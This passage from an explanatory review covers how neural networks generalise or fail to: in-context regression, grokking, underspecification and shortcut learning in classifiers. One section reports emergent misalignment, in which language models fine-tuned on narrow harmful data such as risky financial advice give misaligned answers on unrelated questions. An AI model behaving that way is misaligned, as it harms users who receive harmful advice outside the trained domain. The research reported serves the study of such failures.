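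The assumption is false. In the two-feature example, the weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,\tfrac13)$ both produce $y$ on every training input. In a larger network, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections gives different weights that compute the same function.

Different problems can also have the same solution. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight $w$, and its task is to copy the input. The squared error on the numbers 1 and 2 is $\tfrac12\big[(w-1)^2+(2w-2)^2\big]$, and on 3 and 4 it is $\tfrac12\big[(3w-3)^2+(4w-4)^2\big]$. These are different functions of $w$, but $w=1$ minimises both. A method that solves the first problem therefore also solves the second without training on it, which contradicts the theorem.

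We can still make the weaker claim that, when data are noisy and finite, the weights that are best for the training set usually differ a little from those that are best for new data. But this doesn't imply that using them adds much error. Suppose you estimate an average from $n$ noisy measurements of variance $\sigma^2$ by choosing the value with the smallest squared error on your sample. The expected squared error on new measurements is then only $\sigma^2/n$ higher than if you had used the true average. With 10,000 measurements, the difference is $\sigma^2/10{,}000$. By Ibias's definition, both this estimate and a network that fails on every new input are overfitted.

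The alternative he recommends would also fail under the same definition. This algorithm, Unsupervised Cognition, builds representations of its inputs instead of tuning weights. It scored 95.32% on held-out cases from a breast cancer dataset, so it did not minimise the error on them either, unless identical cases carried conflicting labels. His experiment instead tested whether accuracy falls with repeated training. It did not fall over ten passes through the data, but he trained no neural network for comparison.

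The theorem also concerns in-distribution error, which is error on new inputs that pose nearly the same problem as the training data. Shortcuts cause trouble when the inputs change, and the two-feature example diagnoses that trouble more narrowly than Ibias does. The general solution $(1,0)$ also classifies every training example correctly, and its loss goes to zero as the weights grow. Gradient descent eventually reaches it when exceptions are present and nothing skews the geometry. When the shortcut is $0.5y$ instead of $3y$, gradient descent immediately reaches a solution that still works after the reversal.

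## When does the general solution win?

Gradient descent reached the general solution in some versions of the two-feature example and a harmful one in others, so reducing the loss does not by itself favour narrow solutions. To find out what determines which kind of solution a network learns, researchers have studied a problem whose general and narrow solutions they can both write as formulas. This lets them check, at any point in training, which one the network resembles.

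### Two ways to infer a line from examples

The networks in these experiments are transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence and predicts what comes next. It can often work out a task from a few examples in its input (the prompt) without any change to its weights. This ability is called in-context learning.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on prompts made up of pairs $(x_k, y_k)$. Each $x_k$ is a list of $D$ numbers, and

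$$y_k = w\cdot x_k + \varepsilon_k ,$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The list of slopes $w$ is the task. It stays the same within a prompt and changes between prompts, so the network has to infer it from the earlier pairs before it can predict the next $y$. For training, Raventós and colleagues drew $M$ tasks at random from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve centred on zero) and then used only those $M$. The number $M$ is the task diversity.

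If the $M$ training tasks are the only ones that can occur, the best estimate of the slopes is a weighted average of them:

$$\hat w_{\text{narrow}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

A training task gets a large weight $p_i$ if it fits the pairs in the prompt well. If the task can instead be any draw from the Gaussian, the best estimate is ridge regression, which is ordinary line fitting with a slight pull towards zero:

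$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y .$$

Here $X$ holds the inputs in the prompt, $y$ holds the targets and $I$ is the identity matrix. The ridge formula has no term for the training tasks.

A one-dimensional case shows how the narrow and ridge formulas differ. Suppose the training slopes are −1 and +1, the noise variance is 1, and the prompt has ten observations at $x=1$ whose targets average to the true slope. If $s$ is the sum of those targets, the narrow formula reduces to $\tanh(s)$, which always lies between −1 and 1, and the ridge formula reduces to $s/11$.

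| True slope | Narrow predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

At slope 1, which is in the training data, the narrow predictor is almost exactly right, and ridge is a little low because it shrinks its estimates towards zero. At slope 3, the narrow predictor still gives 1.00, since no average of −1 and +1 can be larger than 1. With a hundred observations, ridge would reach 2.97, but the narrow predictor would still give 1.00. The narrow predictor also fails at 0.5, which lies between the two training slopes, because ten observations are enough to put nearly all the weight on +1.

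For any finite number of training tasks, the narrow predictor has the lowest possible training loss, so a perfect optimiser with unlimited data would always produce it. Surprisingly, real networks often don't learn it.

### How many training tasks does it take?

In their standard set-up, Raventós and colleagues used tasks with eight slopes, prompts of up to 16 pairs and an eight-layer transformer that saw 128 million prompts. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the narrow predictor, performing close to the best possible on those tasks but poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression.

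They then gave the network more prompts per task without adding tasks. Below a threshold somewhere between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra prompts made the network more specialised. Above it, they brought the network's predictions closer to ridge, even though the narrow predictor would still have given a lower training loss.

Too little training does not seem to explain why the network did not specialise. When Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller transformer for four times as long, its threshold stayed between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. Nor does the network seem to have stored all the tasks imprecisely, which would blur the narrow predictor into something more general. They built such a blurred predictor, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still beat it.

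Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. Adding layers to the smaller transformer, or widening them, raised the threshold. Both effects make sense if storing thousands of separate tasks uses capacity that ridge doesn't need. The trade-off can differ between kinds of learner. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel method, which uses fixed features, with a model that learns its own, on pools of 24 to 192 tasks. Greater task diversity improved both on unseen tasks. It also lowered the kernel method's accuracy on the training tasks, while the feature learner mostly just improved.

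The threshold also appears outside linear regression. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a similar competition between memorising and generalising in sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the recent ones. Above roughly 256 training chains, the network memorised only some of them. A straight-line extrapolation suggests that it would memorise none above about 5,000.

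Raventós and colleagues drew their "new" tasks from the same Gaussian distribution as the training tasks. A network that solves them has generalised beyond the tasks it was trained on, but it has not been tested on a different kind of task.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested that harder case in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*. Their tasks are arrows of length 1 in ten dimensions, and the training tasks all lie within an angle $\phi$ of one fixed arrow. The training tasks cover every direction at $\phi=180°$, but at smaller angles they leave out the region around the opposite direction, and the test tasks come from there.

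Without noise, networks trained at angles $\phi$ below about 120° did well inside the training region and badly outside it. Above about 120° they did equally well everywhere, including on tasks 175° from the central arrow. With noise of variance 0.25, the change came at about 135°. The best possible predictor for the training region cannot do equally well everywhere, because its estimate never leaves that region. With $\phi=120°$, a test task at 175° is 55° from the nearest training task. Answering with that training task would give an average squared error of about 0.85, hardly better than the error of 1 from always answering zero.

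The missing region is smaller than the angles suggest, though. In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so the region within 120° of it contains about 94% of all directions, and the region within 135° contains more than 99%. The general solution therefore won only when the training tasks left out a small part of the space, although the tasks in that part were far from anything in the data.

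Networks partly generalised at much smaller angles. Those trained at 45°, a region with less than 1% of all directions, did better outside it than the narrow predictor could, and they handled shorter arrows than any in their training data. At small angles, the narrow solution also had an advantage inside the training region. When a prompt contained only a few pairs, specialised networks predicted better than ordinary least squares because they could use information from training about which slopes were likely.

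Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks while varying the angle and the number of tasks, which ranged from 4 to 2,048. Some networks memorised their tasks, some generalised within the training region, and some generalised to the whole sphere. The number of tasks is not enough to predict which solution a network will learn, because a network trained on many tasks could still generalise only within the training region if those tasks were too similar.

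### Learning the general solution and losing it again

A network can also learn the general solution and later abandon it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on the regression problem and measured their error on new tasks throughout training. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the error first fell towards that of ridge and then rose again as the network specialised. With 362 tasks or more, the network went to ridge and stayed there until training ended. Networks with 182 and 256 tasks finished somewhere in between. (These numbers are far below the threshold in the earlier experiments, so it clearly depends on the details of the network and the data.)

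The change does not show up in the training loss. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) studies a simplified model that can be analysed mathematically. The model's training loss falls steadily at every level of task diversity, but its test loss rises during training when diversity is low and falls when diversity is high.

Carroll and colleagues explain the reversal as a changing balance between loss and complexity. They borrow a result from Bayesian statistics, in which a solution $u$ has a cost of approximately

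$$n\,\ell(u)+\lambda(u)\ln n$$

after $n$ examples, and the solution with the lower cost is preferred. Here $\ell$ is the average loss and $\lambda$ measures complexity, roughly as an effective number of parameters. The loss term grows in proportion to $n$, while the complexity term grows only with its logarithm. A simple but slightly inaccurate solution can therefore lead at first and lose later.

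Suppose the narrow solution's loss is 0.01 lower than the general solution's and its complexity is 20 higher. The narrow solution wins when $0.01\,n$ exceeds $20\ln n$, at about 20,000 examples. If a larger set of tasks shrinks the loss advantage to 0.001, the threshold rises to about 250,000 examples. With very few tasks, the narrow solution is both simpler and more accurate, so the network should learn it from the start, as it did in the experiments.

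Their measurements partly support this account. The estimated complexity of networks that ended at the narrow solution rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge near the task diversity where the reversals began. Above 32 tasks, it stopped rising. They had not expected this, and it may mean that the networks only approximated the narrow predictor.

A bigger difficulty is that the formula predicts the narrow predictor will always replace ridge eventually, however many tasks there are, because its training loss is always lower. Yet the networks trained on 362 or more tasks showed no sign of moving away from ridge. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the cause may be limited capacity, too little training, or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference, but they leave the question open.

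Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found a similar trade-off and tested it more widely. They modelled a network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, with weights that depend on each predictor's loss and complexity. With three adjustable constants, the formula closely matched transformers' predictions in linear regression, classification and guessing an urn's contents from draws, including under training conditions they had not used to set the constants. It also predicted that the time before a network switches away from the general solution grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and their experiments showed the same pattern.

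In this setting, stopping early can preserve a general solution that longer training would destroy. The right time to stop depends on the task diversity. The smaller transformer that Raventós and colleagues trained came closest to ridge after a training time that grew roughly in proportion to $M^{0.47}$, so quadrupling the number of tasks almost doubled that time.

### Grokking and the cost of memorising

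A network can also learn a narrow solution first and a general one later. In 2021 Power and colleagues described networks that first memorised their training data but got almost no held-out examples right, and much later began to get them right. They called this grokking.

The usual example is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. With 113 as the divisor, 100 plus 20 gives 7. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its early failure on the held-out pairs is overfitting rather than out-of-distribution failure, because those pairs come from the same process as the training pairs. The example still shows competition between two solutions that both fit the training data perfectly.

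*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the network contains two mechanisms, or circuits, one that memorises the answers and a general one that computes them. Both can bring the training error close to zero, but weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, which produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorises first and the general circuit gradually takes over.

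The combined length of the weights needed for memorising grows with the number of examples. In the earlier ten-example problem, each private input was 3 for its own example and 0 for all others. Suppose there is no shortcut and every example still needs a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The general feature achieves this with a single weight of 1, however many examples there are. Memorising $n$ examples takes $n$ private weights of $\tfrac13$, with a combined length of $\sqrt n/3$.

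Memorising alone gives a shorter solution than the general feature alone for fewer than nine examples, and a longer one for more than nine. The shortest solution mixes the two methods and gives the general feature a weight of $n/(n+9)$, which is 0.10 for one example, 0.50 for nine and 0.92 for a hundred. This linear problem therefore moves gradually from memorising to the general feature as examples are added. In the analysis by Varma and colleagues, the network may instead switch entirely to one circuit, depending on how quickly a circuit's output grows as its weights increase.

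To test whether only memorisation needs larger weights as the training data grows, researchers trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on enough correct sums to produce an almost purely general circuit. At a given level of confidence, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the data grew, but the general networks did not. Individual runs varied a lot, and the most efficient memorising networks needed smaller weights than some general ones.

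The account implies a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. To test what this predicts for networks that have already generalised, Varma and colleagues trained a network on all the pairs until it answered every one correctly, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero. As the theory predicted, the drop was sharp, and the subset size at which it happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. They saw the same behaviour, which they call ungrokking, on other tasks. The subset contained no new or conflicting examples, so training on less data was enough to turn a general solution into a narrow one.

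The researchers expected that some networks might settle on a mixture of both circuits when the training set was close to the critical size. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with middling accuracy on held-out pairs, one at 83%. This is weaker evidence than the ungrokking result, because the theory allowed for such mixtures but did not require them. The researchers also guess that many of these networks would have generalised fully with more training.

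Grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly, so the account is incomplete. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself tends to keep weights small, which would have a similar effect. They also point out that modular addition is unusual because it has two clearly separate kinds of circuit with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits that each do part of the task, and these may differ widely in how quickly they are learned and how efficient they are.

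The regression networks, an apparent exception, abandoned ridge for the memorising solution because ridge always has a slightly higher training loss. A network with enough capacity and training time can therefore lower its loss by specialising. In modular addition, the general circuit fits the training data as well as memorising does, so the network can switch to it without ending up with a higher training loss.

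### When the general solution is the one nobody wanted

The general solution is the desirable one in regression and modular addition, but in language models it can be harmful. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025 for models fine-tuned on insecure code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a replication in which fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

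A model can fit such data in at least two ways, by giving harmful advice only about money or by giving it about everything. Soligo and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compared the narrow and general solutions after fine-tuning models on harmful advice in a single domain. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general solution. To get the narrow one, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour outside the domain. The general solution had lower loss and was more stable.

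This is consistent with the finding that training favours shortcuts, because the narrow solution here is more complicated than the general one. It has to combine a harmful way of answering with a condition for when to use it. If every training example is about money, none of them rewards the model for checking the topic. The training data in Marcus's copying experiment had a similar gap.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for an easier way to reach the narrow solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the step size. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on unrelated questions. The differences they found were small and shrank as they evaluated more answers, as chance variation would. In most of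 their experiments, behaviour on unrelated questions got worse as the training loss fell. They used only one model and one dataset, and other methods might still succeed.

The solution these fine-tuned models learned is general only in a qualified sense, because they behaved worse on some questions than on others. Zhang and colleagues mention average harmlessness scores from 73 to 99, depending on the question. They also suggest that fine-tuning may erase some of a model's safety training, so that earlier behavior returns. If so, part of the effect would come from forgetting rather than from learning a new general rule. Across two large sets of questions, the fine-tuned models' harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with those of the original model before instruction training. That correlation accounts for only about 9% of the variation, so forgetting may contribute,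 but the result doesn't show that it is the main cause.

A preference for general solutions doesn't guarantee good behaviour outside the training data, because more than one general solution may fit that data and the network may learn the wrong one.

### Is a narrow fit good enough if the data are dense?

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, question whether narrow solutions are a defect. In their view, both brains and artificial networks work by "direct fit", which means they adjust a huge number of connections to fit a huge number of examples, and handle new cases by comparison with similar old ones. Such a system never learns the rule behind the data, but they argue that it doesn't need to if those examples cover nearly every case it will meet.

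They accept that such networks fail outside their training range. In one demonstration, they trained a network with about 180,000 weights on 10,000 points from a sine curve between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range almost perfectly, but its predictions outside the range were useless. They then trained the same network on 30,000 points between −15 and 15 from an irregular curve made by a random process, and it fitted the whole range well. A formula for the sine would not have helped with the second curve, which had no simple rule to discover.

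A general solution can win only if one exists, and much of what people and networks need to learn may have no compact rule. Hasson and colleagues give face recognition as an example. FaceNet, a network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, recognises people who were not in its training data, with 95% to 99% accuracy on common benchmarks. Hasson and colleagues expect it would do poorly on East Asian faces if trained only on Western ones. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* later supported direct fit as a workable way of learning to see. Neither example requires the system to cope with conditions far from its experience.

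Direct fit also requires a stable, structured world, data that are both dense and wide-ranging, and a network with enough capacity, a suitable training objective and some protection against overfitting. Density is the hardest of these requirements to meet. Tripling the range of the curve took three times as many points, but tripling the range in each of ten dimensions, at the same density, would take 59,049 times as many.

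In-context regression provides a test because the narrow predictor is almost exactly this kind of direct fit. It compares the prompt with stored tasks and averages those that match. Raventós and colleagues trained on $2^{20}$ tasks, about a million, and varied the number of slopes from 8 to 32. As the number of slopes grew, the narrow predictor's answers on new tasks moved further from those of ridge, while the transformer's answers stayed close to ridge throughout.

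A rough calculation shows why the narrow predictor falls behind. We look only at a task's direction and count a new task as covered if some training task lies within 30° of it. With 8 slopes, one training task covers about 1 in 800 directions, so a million tasks are plenty. With 32 slopes, one task covers about 1 in 26 billion, and a million tasks together cover at most 0.004% of all directions. The transformer's threshold rose only from about $2^{14}$ tasks to about $2^{16}$ over the same range, so dense coverage cannot explain its success with 32 slopes.

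Hasson and colleagues estimate that faces vary along a hundred dimensions or more. They could argue that real data vary in fewer ways than their raw size suggests, and that a network needs to cover only those, but 8 million people are still far too few to fill a hundred dimensions densely. If the estimate is right, FaceNet must also exploit regularities that hold across faces, much as the transformers exploited the fact that every task was a straight line.

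## How do image and text classifiers fail on unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers can write down the general solution to linear regression or modular addition and check whether a network has learned it. Nobody has a formula for recognising a dog in a photograph or deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so researchers have to infer what a network learned from its answers to unusual inputs. A simple first step is to train the same network several times and see whether the copies agree.

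### Same training, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested for underspecification, in which equally accurate solutions behave differently on other data. They began with a standard model of an epidemic that has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early data can determine only that difference.

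Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day. A transmission rate of 0.4 with an infectious period $D$ of 5 days fits this growth, and so does a rate of 0.25 with a period of 20 days. The two versions give nearly the same curve at first, but by the standard formula, about 15% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first version and about 48% in the second. In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, equally good fits gave peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of $D$ from which the fitting procedure started.

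To look for the same effect in image networks, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet fifty times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They also took Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network already trained on a much bigger photograph collection, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet thirty times, varying both the seed and the way of choosing starting weights. They then ran stress tests on ImageNet-C and ObjectNet. ImageNet-C contains artificially damaged copies of the ImageNet test images, and they used the strongest damage setting. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

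| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the fifty copies would differ by about half a point on ordinary images and about 11 points on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images barely helped predict its score on damaged ones, and none of the correlations was clearly different from zero. On ObjectNet the copies varied less, and for BiT the ordinary score had some predictive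 value (a rank correlation of 0.47).

However, most of the drop in accuracy was common to all the copies. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, and the choice of seed moved the result by only a few points either way. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two causes of failure. In a structural failure, using the shortcut gives the best possible held-out score, so every well-trained copy should use it. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. In an underspecified failure, a sound predictor would get just as good a held-out score as the faulty one, so the copies can differ.

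The differences between copies are evidence of underspecification. The drop that all copies share could have a structural cause, but it could also come from a bias common to every training run, or from images that are harder to recognise. Changing the seed explores only a small part of the possible solutions, so the experiment probably understates how much solutions that fit the training data can differ.

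The medical results are weaker. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied significantly more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set (p = 0.007), although only 287 images came from the new camera. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier seemed to vary more on some skin types than others, but D'Amour and colleagues report tests for four types, and only one varied clearly more than sampling noise would explain (p = 0.03). Four tests would produce at least one result that low by chance about 11% of the time.

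### One hundred copies of a language classifier

Seeds made a much larger difference in an experiment on language. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of determining whether one sentence implies another. They trained networks on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. One possible shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. To detect it, they used HANS, a set of sentence pairs, many of which make such shortcuts give the wrong answer. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

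Researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, on the same training data. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI pairs. On average, two copies agreed on 93.1% of the labels. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs, and all 100 were wrong on 526. But on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

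Guessing would give 50% on these pairs, so even the best copy was far from a general solution. On most kinds of sentence where the overlap rule is right, every copy still scored above 90%, so the better copies weren't simply avoiding the answer "yes". Scores varied widely in only one of the six main categories in HANS, the pairs where word overlap misleads but the shared words don't form an unbroken stretch of the first sentence. In the other five, the copies behaved similarly, so the training data and the pretrained weights together determined most of their behaviour on unfamiliar sentences.

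Small test sets can exaggerate differences between copies. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings of the smaller version of BERT on a paraphrase task. The test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but this fell to an estimated 0.21 after removing the effect of which sentences happened to be in the test. For the larger version, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of that variation reflected real differences between copies. Noise on this scale could explain the narrow spread on MNLI, but not a range of 66 points.

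The successful and unsuccessful copies also seem to have found different kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how Juneja and colleagues grouped the same 100 copies by whether a path of low loss connects their weights. This grouping was almost the same as the one based on HANS scores. The copies that relied on word overlap are in a different low-loss region from those that made some use of grammar, and a copy's region can't be identified from its MNLI score.

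D'Amour and colleagues reproduced this instability and found similar variation in how much models relied on another shortcut, gender stereotypes. They pretrained five BERT models and fine-tuned each twenty times to judge how similar two sentences are. They then checked whether each fine-tuned model rated "a woman is walking" as more similar than "a man is walking" to the same sentence about a doctor or another profession. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the fine-tuned models, while their scores on the ordinary test stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

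### Does a better test score predict better results elsewhere?

Across a wide range of models, in-distribution accuracy usually reveals a lot about performance on other data, although these experiments could suggest otherwise. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a new image by finding the most similar training images. For each model, they plotted accuracy on new data against accuracy on an ordinary test.

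They used a stretched scale that converts accuracy into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 98% becomes 2. On this scale the points fell close to a straight line,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution accuracy}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the conversion and $a$ and $b$ depend on the two datasets. For 1,060 CIFAR-10 models tested on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. For 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, it explained 98.4%. The fit was looser for photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, at 88.1% for pretrained models and 53.6% for models trained from scratch.

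Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it. The line usually lay below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal, so better models still lost accuracy on the new data. On CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbours classifier, which doesn't use gradient descent, followed the same line as the deep networks. In that case at least, the loss of accuracy can't come only from how gradient descent chooses between features.

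The strong correlation is compatible with the seed experiments because they cover different ranges of in-distribution accuracy. Suppose a model's OOD accuracy equals its in-distribution accuracy minus 10 points, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1 point. Among models whose in-distribution accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, in-distribution accuracy explains 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. Among retrained copies whose in-distribution accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, it explains 1%. An ordinary test is therefore informative for choosing between an old network and a much better one, but almost useless for choosing between two copies with nearly equal scores.

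On some datasets, accuracies don't follow the line even across quite different models. Miller and colleagues found the clearest case in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting tumours, where the OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from the new hospital. The variation remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, so an unlucky seed was not the only cause. The line was also unreliable when they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images. They partly explained this exception with a simple mathematical model in which the correlation depends on how the covariance of the input features changes in the new data.

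### A pneumonia detector in three hospital systems

Hospitals differ in their equipment and in their patients, and a network can confuse one kind of difference with the other. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health and from Mount Sinai Hospital. Its AUC was 0.931 for new patients from those two places, but 0.815 for patients from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

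Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. Because of that difference, ranking images by hospital alone gives a high score. In the combined test set, about 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other cases came from the NIH. If every Mount Sinai image is ranked above every NIH image, the pneumonia case ranks higher in about 73% of pairs containing one image with pneumonia and one without. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital and are tied. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 when they ran this test.

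A separate network, trained to identify the hospital system an image came from, was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of an image were enough by themselves. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) later described the pneumonia network itself as having learned to identify hospitals with near-perfect accuracy, but that is an inference, since the accuracy figure comes from the separate network.

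A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the pneumonia network used the hospital an image came from as a clue. Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied only the share of cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
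|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the hospital was useless as a clue, and the network did about equally well in both tests. The more the rates differed, the better the network did on patients from the training hospitals, but it did no better on patients from Indiana.

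It is less certain that the clue made the network worse at recognising pneumonia. The Indiana scores fell as the rates diverged, but the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% interval for the lowest score runs from 0.552 to 0.730. The original network, trained on the natural data, had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, which was no worse than its AUC within Mount Sinai (0.805) or NIH (0.733) alone. Most of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 may therefore be due to an inflated first score, not a reduced ability to recognise pneumonia.

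### Location, texture and colour

Geirhos and colleagues proposed that many failures like these happen because the network learned a shortcut. They classify the rules a network could learn by which tests each rule passes, and define a shortcut as a rule that passes the held-out test but fails on data from elsewhere.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a small example in which each image contains either a star or a moon. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. An ordinary fully connected network classifies new images well if they follow the same pattern. When the shapes appear in other corners, its accuracy falls to chance because it has learned to classify by location, not shape.

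Location is the easier rule to compute from raw pixels. If the shapes are white on black, a classifier can give every pixel in the two star corners a weight of +1 and every pixel in the two moon corners −1. The weighted sum is positive for stars and negative for moons, so one layer is enough. Recognising a star wherever it appears requires considering several pixels in combination. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network would avoid this particular shortcut by design, since it treats all positions alike.

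Nothing in the training images shows that the network should classify them by shape. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution depends on what people want from the network. They also point out that animals take shortcuts. Rats in a maze once seemed to distinguish subtly different colours, but they stopped doing so when the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

Image classifiers often rely on shortcuts such as the background or surface texture. Networks have failed to recognise cows on beaches and have labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Standard networks classify a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets don't remove these shortcuts, because cows do stand on grass most of the time.

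A network can also ignore useful information when no obvious shortcut exists. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) recorded the same slices of prostate tissue as colour images of stained tissue and as infrared images whose ten channels carry information about the tissue's chemistry. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each kind of image to detect tumours, and repeated the comparison with 15 different splits of the patients into training and test groups. Test accuracy was 76.4% with the infrared images and 83.9% with the stained images, even though the infrared images contain more information. The confidence intervals for accuracy overlap slightly, but the AUCs, 83.0% and 90.8%, are clearly different.

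Oh and colleagues then used another network to turn the infrared images into artificial stained ones. A classifier trained on the artificial images reached 83.2%, so the infrared data did contain what the first classifier had missed. (The converting network had real stained images to learn from. Tumour labels alone might not have been enough to guide training to the same features.)

To find out what the infrared classifier was using, Oh and colleagues blurred each image until only its average spectrum remained, then trained again. Accuracy fell by less than half a point on the infrared images, but by more than 20% on the stained images. The original infrared classifier had therefore learned almost nothing about the arrangement of the tissue that helped with new patients. They attribute this to simplicity bias.

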